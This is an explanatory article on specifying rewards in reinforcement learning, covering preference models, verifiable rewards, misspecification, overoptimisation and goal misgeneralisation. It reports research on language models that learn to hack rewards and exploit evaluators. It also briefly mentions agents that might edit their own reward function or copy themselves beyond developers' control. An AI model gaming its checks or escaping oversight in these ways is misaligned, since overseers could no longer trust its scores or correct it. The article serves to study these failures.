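# Specifying the Reward in Reinforcement Learning: Where the Errors Enter and Who Should Decide

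## What a reward function is and where rewards come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) that rates the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs to play Go and the video game Dota 2, and to race simulated cars faster than champion drivers. AI companies also use it in the later stages of training language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants.

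In each of these cases, somebody decided what would earn reward. The training procedure then searches for the behaviour that scores highest by that standard, whether or not the score captures what anyone intended.

### The loop

At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent's direct control, then moves to the next state, and the reward function assigns a number to the step.

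Suppose a small robot carrying a mug is on a floor of square tiles, with a table three steps straight ahead. The state is the tile the robot occupies, and the actions are to move one tile forward, back, left or right. The programmer sets a reward of 10 for the step that reaches the table, where the run ends, and 0 for every other step.

A language model fits the same loop. The state is the user's request plus the text produced so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Often the only reward that matters arrives when the answer is complete.

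Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. A policy can involve chance. For example, on a given tile the robot might go forward with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. Early in training, the robot moves almost at random. Some runs happen to reach the table, usually by a roundabout route, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the actions that led to high total rewards.

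### Return and discounting

The total that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Later rewards usually count for a little less. If r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a robot that walks straight to the table earns 0 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 10 = 9.801. (Some texts discount the first step as well, which gives 9.703. That shrinks every return by the same proportion, so the best route stays the best.) Where chance plays a part, as it would on a slippery floor, training aims at the average return.

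Suppose the robot takes a detour and needs five steps. Its return is 0.99⁴ × 10 = 9.606, slightly less than for the direct route. With γ = 1 both routes earn 10, and nothing in the reward favours the shorter one. With γ = 0.5 the direct route earns 2.5 and the detour 0.625, so the two extra steps reduce the return by three quarters. The discount factor, though it looks like a technical setting, is a person's choice about how much speed matters relative to everything else.

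All this rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that people can express any goal as the maximisation of a sum of single numbers. This is easy to accept for the robot but harder for a hospital or a chatbot, where speed, safety, fairness and cost must all be put on one scale before training can begin.

### Code written by hand

The oldest way to supply rewards is to write a program that computes them. The robot's reward function is one line of code. Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that the one for Go is hardly longer: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for every move before the end. Even this function required a decision, because the rule sets that Go players use disagree in some rare cases about who has won. The developers had to adopt one that yields a computable score for any game.

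Most hand-written rewards are less tidy. For Dota 2, OpenAI's team added up several signals from the game, weighted by how important people who knew the game thought each one was, and later adjusted the weights a handful of times. When the team tried rewarding only wins and losses, Mathewson recounts, training ran about ten times slower and stalled for a while partway. The extra terms are an example of shaping, which rewards intermediate steps to speed up learning, but they also made the experts' opinions about good play part of the goal.

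Games suit this approach because the software already tracks the score, the positions and the winner. A programmer who wants a robot to scramble an egg, or a chatbot to give a tactful answer, has no such variable to read.

### A model fitted to human comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define in code. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability to create a reward for complex tasks. The agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so asking a person to rate every step would have taken far too long. Instead, the researchers trained a second neural network, a reward model, to predict the person's judgments and used its predictions as the reward.

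Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and learned to increase the reward predicted by a reward model. The system picked pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person marked the better clip in each pair, typically taking three to five seconds. Further training adjusted the reward model to fit all the answers so far. The experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task whose reward would be hard to write in code.

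The step from choices to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each option a score s and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. In their version, a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps. For language models, the options are two answers to the same request, and each answer gets one score (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026).

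Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a clip in which the robot carries the mug level and 0.5 to a clip in which it sways. The difference is 1.5, and 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) is 0.82, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the level carry about 82 times in 100. Fitting means changing the scores until the model's predictions match people's answers. The penalty for each answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the person chooses the level carry, the penalty is about 0.2 and the scores change little. If the person chooses the swaying one, the penalty is about 1.7 and fitting moves the two scores closer together. The formula also works in reverse. If people choose the level carry 75 times in 100, the best-fitting difference between the scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

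A large gap between two options' scores means that people choose between them predictably, not necessarily that the difference matters a great deal to them. A single score fitted to many people's answers also blends their disagreements. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time, so the predicted probability that the rater picks the higher-scoring option never rises above 95 per cent, however wide the gap.

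Comparisons of equally long clips also cannot determine the reward's zero point. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every step's reward leaves the predictions unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to average zero. But the constant can change which policy is best. If every step's reward rises by 1, the robot earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 × 11, or about 12.8, by taking the direct route to the table. It earns 100 by wandering the floor forever and collecting 1 per step, so the best policy is never to deliver the mug.

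### An automatic check

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by checking the finished result. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run code against a test suite, or pass a proof to a proof checker. These rewards are called verifiable rewards. They overlap with hand-written reward code (the win-or-loss rule in Go is also a kind of check), but they usually depend only on the result, not on how the agent reached it.

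The Chinese company DeepSeek described an influential scheme in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, coding and logic problems, one of its models received two equally weighted rewards: an accuracy reward for a correct answer and a format reward for keeping to a prescribed layout. In mathematics, the model had to give its final result in a set form, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could check it. The engineers did not use learned reward models in this part of the training because they had observed that a model tends to exploit them when trained at large scale.

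*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to verify an answer does not settle what to reward or by how much. Zeng and colleagues give the values from one reproduction of DeepSeek's work: +1 for the right format and −1 for the wrong one; +2 for a full match with the known answer, −1.5 for a partial mismatch, and −2 for an answer that is missing or unreadable. Somebody chose to penalize a bad guess less than a missing answer, so training on these values favors guessing over not answering. The larger limit is that verification requires a right answer to check against, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes, and some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have none.

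### Mixtures

Developers of language models now combine these sources. One common combination is the rubric, a list of written criteria. A judge, often another language model, scores the answer on each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) expresses the reward as the weighted sum of these scores. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on clarity, an answer that scores 1 on accuracy and 0.5 on clarity gets a reward of 0.85. People write the criteria and weights much as they would write code, and the judge makes assessments that code cannot.

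Companies differ in how they produce rewards. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has replaced conventional reward models with rubrics, using the model in training as the judge, and it needs only a small set of human annotations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the company still uses crowd workers to choose between outputs, and that later training aims at the values in a written constitution. People remain involved at both companies, though more of their influence now comes through written criteria.

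### True objective, proxy reward and behaviour

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) also use the example of a robot moving a mug. The designer wants the robot to move the mug to a new place within a certain time, without damaging the mug or anything else. Rudner and Toner call this goal the ideal specification. The design specification is what the designer writes down, perhaps a formula with penalties for slowness and for passing too close to objects, and the revealed specification is what the robot then does. The more usual terms for these three are the true objective, the proxy reward and the learned behaviour.

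If a vase stands on the second tile of the robot's path, walking through it still earns 9.801, while going round it takes five steps and earns 9.606. Training therefore favours the straight line, and the robot breaks the vase for an extra 0.195, because the reward function has no term for vases. Adding a term helps only if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 0.1 for breakage, the straight line earns 9.702, which is still more than the detour. With a penalty of 0.2, it earns 9.603, which is slightly less. The programmer has to list the things that matter and also weight them correctly against each other.

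This is misspecification, a difference between the proxy reward and the true objective that changes which behaviour is best. Other sources of reward can be misspecified too. A reward model has the same blind spot if the clips never show the vase. An automatic check can be too narrow, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately constructs a small example. A language model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, giving a twelve-digit answer. The checker tests only the last pair, so it never rejects a correct answer, but it gives the same reward for any of the 1,023 wrong ways of filling the first ten places with ones and twos. A model that gets its reward by getting only the last pair right is reward hacking, which means scoring high on the proxy in a way that fails the true objective.

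The return helps to distinguish failures of learning from faults in the proxy. If the robot wanders for twenty steps before it finds the table, its return is about 8.3 out of a possible 9.8. It has not learned to maximise the proxy, and more training or a better algorithm may fix this. The robot that breaks the vase gets the highest possible return, so its training curve looks perfect, and more training would only make it break vases more reliably. No measurement of the proxy will reveal this fault; someone has to compare the robot's behaviour with what people wanted.

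A system can also do harm when the proxy matches its designer's wishes exactly. Rudner and Toner mention designers who are malicious, or merely indifferent to the damage. For example, the vase may belong to a neighbour, and the robot's owner may not care about it. The error is then in the objective itself, and correcting it means deciding that the neighbour's wishes count.

Their brief defines the ideal by reference to the designer, as most technical work does. But for anyone living with the system, the true objective is what the people concerned want from it, and those people may never have met the designer. Even when contractors compared clips for Christiano and colleagues, the aim came from the researchers, who wrote the one- or two-sentence task descriptions the contractors worked from. Mathewson sees an ethical problem in this, especially where the people who design rewards and the people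 who live with the results are separate groups. Any reward function therefore raises the questions of how the proxy can go wrong and whose objective it should represent.

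## Why a mistake in the reward does more damage than a mistake elsewhere

A reinforcement learning system can go wrong because the learning algorithm has a bug, the simulator gets the physics wrong, or training stops too soon. Mistakes in the reward are the most worrying because developers find faults mainly by watching the score, which is calculated from the reward.

### Faults that lower the score and faults that raise it

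In *μPRL* (2024), Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues reviewed 2,787 posts about reinforcement learning programs on programming forums and GitHub, and classified the real faults. Some developers had trained for too few episodes or chosen an unsuitable network. Others had started every run from the same state, so the agent saw little of its environment. Faults like these usually make the agent perform badly. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) gives the example of a program for CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, whose developer had left out exploration (trying new actions). Anyone who knows what a good agent scores on CartPole can see that something is wrong.

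When the reward is wrong, correctly fixing a mistake elsewhere can make the result worse. Suppose the reward gives the mug-carrying robot a higher return for walking through the vase than for going round it, but a bug in the learning algorithm makes the robot settle for the detour. The developer sees that the return is below the best possible and fixes the bug, and the robot then walks straight through the vase.

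Developers use the proxy return to choose between algorithms, settings and saved versions of the agent, so every improvement they make optimises the same proxy further. If a bad behaviour earns the highest return, faults elsewhere in the system make the agent less likely to learn it, and fixing those faults makes it more likely. The training program cannot detect the mistake in the reward because it has no other measure to compare with the return, and collecting more data does not provide one.

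This argument applies only to misspecifications, the mistakes in a reward that stay hidden. Thomas and colleagues list several others that visibly hurt learning, such as a reward so rare that the agent hardly ever finds it.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

A designer might accept that the proxy leaves things out and hope that it at least never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that hope is justified. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if two policies A and B exist such that

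J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B)

where J is a policy's average return. Changing from B to A then looks like progress and is a step backwards. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can ever lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2), so the rewards are hackable. If the proxy omits only the kitchen, it gives equal reward to some sets of rooms that differ in true value, but it never ranks a worse set above a better one among the eight possible sets.

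This no longer holds when policies can act at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. It averages 0.5 under both rewards. Another policy always cleans only the kitchen, which earns 0 from the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is trivial (every policy gets the same return) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order).

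The core of the proof is short, at least for policies that can pick a plan at random at the start of a run and stick to it. Two unhackable, non-trivial rewards must share a best policy and a worst one. A mixture that plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise can give any return in between, depending on λ. Suppose another policy, P, is worth as much as the mixture with λ = 0.6 under the true reward, but only as much as the mixture with λ = 0.4 under the proxy. The mixture with λ = 0.5 is then worse than P under the true reward but better under the proxy, which is a reversal. To avoid reversals, the two values of λ must agree for every policy, which makes the rewards equivalent.

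The theorem still applies if designers consider only policies that score near the top of the proxy, or only policies that choose actions with almost no randomness. It does not cover a finite list of policies, for which a non-trivial and unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward is guaranteed to exist unless the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies that exception as a small correction.

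The theorem shows what is possible but gives little indication of what is likely. In the coin example the owner loses half a room's cleaning, and training might never move from one of those policies to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what worries developers. It starts from a reference policy, such as the way people already do the job, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a formal version, in which the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. A proxy that brings a smaller improvement than expected is therefore not hackable under this definition, though it is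 under the stricter one.

Even so, the theorem means that a designer cannot make a proxy safe to maximise without limit by leaving out only what seems unimportant. Safety has to come from restricting the available policies, limiting how far training optimises the proxy, or checking the result before anyone relies on it.

### Goodhart's law and the turning point

Economists met the same problem in monetary policy. Goodhart's law, which dates back to work by Charles Goodhart in 1975, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Exam marks, for example, track what students know until the pressure to score well makes cheating worthwhile.

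*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on a proxy reward can raise the true return at first and then lower it. A policy can be described by its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of those counts weighted by the rewards. The achievable visit counts form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Training first moves the counts in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true return if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the counts reach a face of the shape, they have to move along it, and this new direction may lower the true return.

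Suppose a robot has three minutes to deliver mugs. A careful delivery takes two minutes, and a careless one takes one minute and breaks the mug. The proxy reward counts every delivery, while the true reward counts only whole mugs, which are all that the people waiting want. If the robot starts idle, the steepest increase in the proxy comes from increasing both kinds of delivery equally. This continues until the robot makes one of each and has no time left, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 1. The proxy can then rise only if the robot replaces its careful delivery with two careless ones, which raises the proxy to 3 and lowers the true reward to 0. The proxy had the same error from the start, but the error did no harm while there was time for both kinds of delivery.

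Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward starts to fall. The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the proxy gained per unit of distance travelled drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the mug example, the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 1.00. The proxy gained per unit is 1.41 on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so the rule stops training at the turn. A developer who believed that the angle was at most 15 degrees would use a threshold of 0.37, train past the turn, and end up with three broken mugs. The rule therefore works only if developers know how wrong the reward might be, which they cannot learn from training.

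To see how common the fall is, the researchers generated small artificial worlds (grids, cliffs, trees and random networks of states) with random true rewards and proxies at varying distances from them. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and kind of environment. Nobody chose these proxies to capture a real aim, so the 19.3 per cent does not estimate how often designers fail. The results do show that the effect can occur without special ingenuity from the agent and that it is far from universal.

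### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the claim that better learning makes a faulty reward worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* describes their experiments in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote true rewards and nine faulty proxies for these simulations. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced the intended quantity with a different one, and one measured traffic on only part of the road. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They varied the size of the agent's network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and in some cases also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

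One of the traffic proxies replaced average commuting time with average speed, a seemingly equivalent measure. The agent controlled some of the cars at a junction where a slip road joins a highway. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute. A stopped car's speed cannot fall below zero, but its journey time keeps growing while it waits.

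The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly at some network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these jumps phase transitions and warn that they come with little notice, so extrapolating from smaller agents would miss them. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated, even for agents that were exploiting the difference between them, so a positive correlation is weak evidence of safety. The team also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

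In the insulin case, the proxy was a medical measure of risk, and larger networks reduced that risk but used more insulin. The extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented, at $0.32 a unit and $1,350 a visit. This counts as a failure because the researchers took the view of a patient with little money, for whom the true objective is the lowest expected cost. The proxy would have been the right reward for a patient who cares only about the health risk.

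These agents were small by present standards, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same weakness in every current way of training language models by reinforcement, whether the reward comes from human ratings, another model's ratings or automatic checks. The link between capability and hacking is not simple, however. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained language models on a proxy reward that the models could cheat and kept the true reward for evaluation. Most models, when trained as their developers had released them, did not learn to cheat and still benefited from the imperfect reward. Many did begin to cheat if they had first been trained on examples that contained cheating. Llama 3.1 8B did not cheat even then, unlike the other models of about its size. Susceptibility depended on architecture and earlier training data as well as on capacity.

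How much reward a model can earn honestly also affects whether it hacks. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that solve problems legitimately for a while and then go back to hacking. The researchers capped the number of correct solutions that could count in each training step, and hacking returned sooner when they lowered the cap from 50 to 10. With easier problems, one of the two models they tested never went back to hacking. A model too weak for its task may therefore cheat more than a stronger one would.

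Developers can get advance notice of a sudden shift, but only if they run tests separate from the reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks three abilities during training, all of which rise before sustained hacking begins. Models first get better at judging whether their own solution is correct, then at predicting whether the evaluator will accept it, and then at reasoning about ways to exploit the evaluator.

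### Over-optimised reward models

Pan and colleagues wrote their faults by hand, but the faults in a reward model fitted to human comparisons come from imperfect learning. Measuring the damage directly would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

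They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, d. The gold score R then followed

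R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The starting model scores 0. In both formulas, α stands for the early gain and β for the error that builds up as optimisation continues.

For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d = 2, and at d = 4 the result is no better than the starting model. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at just under 150 answers, while reaching d = 4 would take about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. In both cases, the proxy score keeps rising after the true score starts to fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using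 data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Ordinary noise does not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus a random error, and the true score and the error follow bell curves with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and luck, so each extra point on the proxy raises the true score by half a point on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that where the true score falls, the cause must be either errors with a different distribution or kinds of answers that the proxy systematically misjudges.

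Larger proxies and more data both helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, which is in some tension with Pan and colleagues' findings. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. In these experiments, the amount of optimisation and the quality of the proxy mattered far more than the size of the language model.

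Later work confirms the general pattern but shows that the curve does not always have the same shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that under best-of-n the true score sometimes falls from the start, and sometimes stays flat or falls for a long stretch before it suddenly improves, so a developer who stops at the first dip could stop too early.

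Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a clear law for the amount of data, which the earlier study could not. With M comparisons and a KL divergence from the starting model of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The fit was close, although a plain logarithm did almost as well for their smallest proxy. By the formula alone, a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the best achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. The permitted divergence from the starting model should grow only with the logarithm of the data. In both studies a model stood in for people, whose judgments are less consistent. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted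 existing answers without training a policy.

### Faults in the simulator and accidents in training

Faults in other parts of a system can also raise the score. Many agents train in a simulator or a learned model of the world, and if it is wrong, they can learn behaviour that works only there. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive without shooting. Some of these agents found a bug that held their plane still at the start of the level while the simulation ran on, so they kept collecting the survival reward. *AI Safety 101* points out that even a reward that describes the aim perfectly can be hacked if its implementation has a bug.

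*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* states the parallel between simulator errors and reward errors mathematically. It calls a simulator exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality, a definition copied from the one for hackable rewards. Every such case can be rewritten as reward hacking, but not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as simulator exploitation. Simulators are worse in one respect, because restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee that a safe, non-trivial approximation exists, as it does for rewards.

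A simulator fault is easier to discover than a misspecified reward. A robot that has learned to exploit errors in the simulator's physics will fail in the real world, and the same reward function will give it a low return there. But if the reward function has no penalty for breaking vases, the return will stay high even when the robot breaks them in a real house.

Unsafe exploration can cause damage even when the reward is correct. The robot's first, nearly random moves may break the vase even if the penalty for breakage is large. The agent will learn from the accident, but if the damage is permanent, it can be worse than the effects of a misspecified reward. It is rarely hidden, though, because the penalty lowers the return at once. Developers can respond by training the robot in simulation or blocking dangerous actions, without rethinking what they wanted it to do.

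### The right reward and the wrong goal

The most serious rival to a faulty reward as a source of damage is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple video game with program-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

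The reward contained no mistake, but in the training levels the agent earned the same reward whether it aimed for the coin or for the right-hand end. It therefore had no way to tell the two goals apart, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The same happened with other cues. After training to reach a yellow line in a maze, an agent that had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Whether that is an error depends on whether its designers cared about the colour or the shape.

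In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

People often use "outer misalignment" for a reward that fails to express the aim, and "inner misalignment" for an agent that learns a different goal from the one the reward expresses. *Reward Function Design* explains how inner misalignment can arise in systems that learn an estimate of future reward and use it to judge their plans. Training fits the estimate to the reward in situations the agent has met, but the estimate may differ from the reward in other situations. The reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function or to copy itself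 out of the developers' control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both kinds of failure can occur together, when an agent trained on a flawed reward also misgeneralises it.

Goal misgeneralisation is troublesome for the same two reasons as reward errors: it leaves the training score high, and it can get worse as the agent becomes more competent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that an agent with a better model of the world may plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

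*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves how easily training can leave an agent with the wrong goal. If returns range from 0 to 1, and the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in only one training level in a hundred, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can come within 0.01 of the best possible average return. Training that stops at that level of accuracy can therefore end with this policy. The paper's remedy is to have an adversary choose the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return. In theory this eliminates the problem. In the paper's experiments, current versions of the method reduced it but did not always remove it.

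The remedy assumes that the reward is correct in those rare levels, so that developers can expose goal misgeneralisation by moving the coin and checking the agent's score. If the reward is wrong there too, the adversary can't use it to find levels where the agent fails, and the score after moving the coin is weak evidence of which goal the agent learned.

### How far the claim holds

Each of these faults needs a different kind of evidence to expose it.

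| Fault | Score during training | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the learning algorithm | Usually low | The training score |
| Unsafe exploration | Drops with each accident | The accident |
| Faulty simulator | High | The same reward, measured in the real world |
| Goal misgeneralisation | High | The same reward, measured in unfamiliar situations |
| Misspecified reward | High | A judgment that does not come from the reward |

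Mistakes in the reward are harder to catch by testing than mistakes elsewhere. Testing against the reward can catch the other four kinds of fault, provided that someone tests in the right place and, with exploration, that the first accident is bearable, but a misspecified reward passes all of those tests. The evidence better supports this claim than the saying that the reward is where bugs enter, which is too strong if taken literally. Developers make mistakes everywhere, and the reward function is one category among several in the taxonomy by Thomas and colleagues. However, that taxonomy is likely to undercount faults that look like success, because it draws on posts by people who had noticed a problem.

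A mistake in the reward does not always do great harm. Four of the nine faulty proxies that Pan and colleagues tried never lowered the true reward, and most of the models in *Countdown-Code* gained from an imperfect proxy. The danger is greatest where optimisation is strong, where the proxy omits something that competes with what it measures, and where the people who would notice the damage have no say in judging the results.

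## Writing a reward function by hand: common mistakes and tests for them

A designer who writes a reward function by hand must turn a goal into a numerical reward for each step. A few goals cannot be expressed this way, however careful the designer is. But skilled designers also make mistakes with goals that one line of code could express.

### What a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that maximising a sum of rewards can express any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a person's preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does in a run. The preferences also cover gambles, such as a coin toss between a quick delivery and a slow one. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward function can match such preferences if and only if the preferences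 meet five conditions.

Completeness requires the person, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. Independence requires a preference for A over B to remain when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Under temporal indifference, adding the same step before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them by that step's discount factor, but may not change it in any other way.

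Four axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, are enough to give every history a numerical utility. A designer could then reward each step with the change in utility, but calculating that change might require a record of the entire run. Adding temporal indifference removes this requirement and allows a Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depends only on the latest step.

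*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple task that no Markov reward captures. An agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. The state is just the agent's position. If a reward makes always going left and always going up both best policies, then both moves are best in every square, so any policy that mixes the two is also best, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains.

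A smaller version of the problem shows why no choice of numbers helps. A robot passes a pillar on the left or right in each of two rooms, and its owner wants it to choose the same side both times. Let a and b be the rewards for left and right in the first room, and c and d the discounted rewards for left and right in the second. The acceptable routes have total rewards of a + c and b + d, and the unacceptable ones have a + d and b + c. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable routes cannot both have higher totals than the unacceptable ones.

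The goal violates the condition of temporal indifference, because the better side in the second room depends on which side the robot took in the first. This is easy to fix by recording the first choice in the state and giving a reward of 1 when the robot takes the same side in the second room.

Firm limits are harder to handle. A robot's owner might want as many deliveries as possible, provided that the average noise stays within an allowance. A noisy run delivers one mug and goes one unit over the allowance, while a quiet run delivers nothing and stays one unit under. Running noisily every time breaks the limit, so the owner prefers to alternate noisy and quiet runs. But if half the runs in each plan are replaced with quiet ones, the plan that was always noisy delivers half a mug per run and just meets the limit, while the alternating plan delivers only a quarter. The owner's preference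 has reversed, which independence forbids, so no reward expresses it. The numbers come from an abstract example by Bowling and colleagues. A designer can subtract a penalty for noise instead, but that is a different goal, since enough deliveries would then make up for any amount of noise.

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all, so the designer needs to know where the agent will operate. For a known, finite environment, they also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. The procedure requires a precise description of which policies are acceptable, which designers of large systems rarely have.

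### Bonuses for progress

Shaping, the extra reward for intermediate steps, can speed up learning, but it can also easily spoil a correct reward.

Suppose the designer of the mug-carrying robot keeps the 10 for reaching the table, three steps away, and adds 1 for every step towards it and nothing for a step away. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight there earns

1 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.99² × 11 = 12.8

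But the robot can also step forward, step back and repeat this forever. It then earns 1 on every other step, which comes to

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) = 50.3

The best policy is therefore never to deliver the mug.

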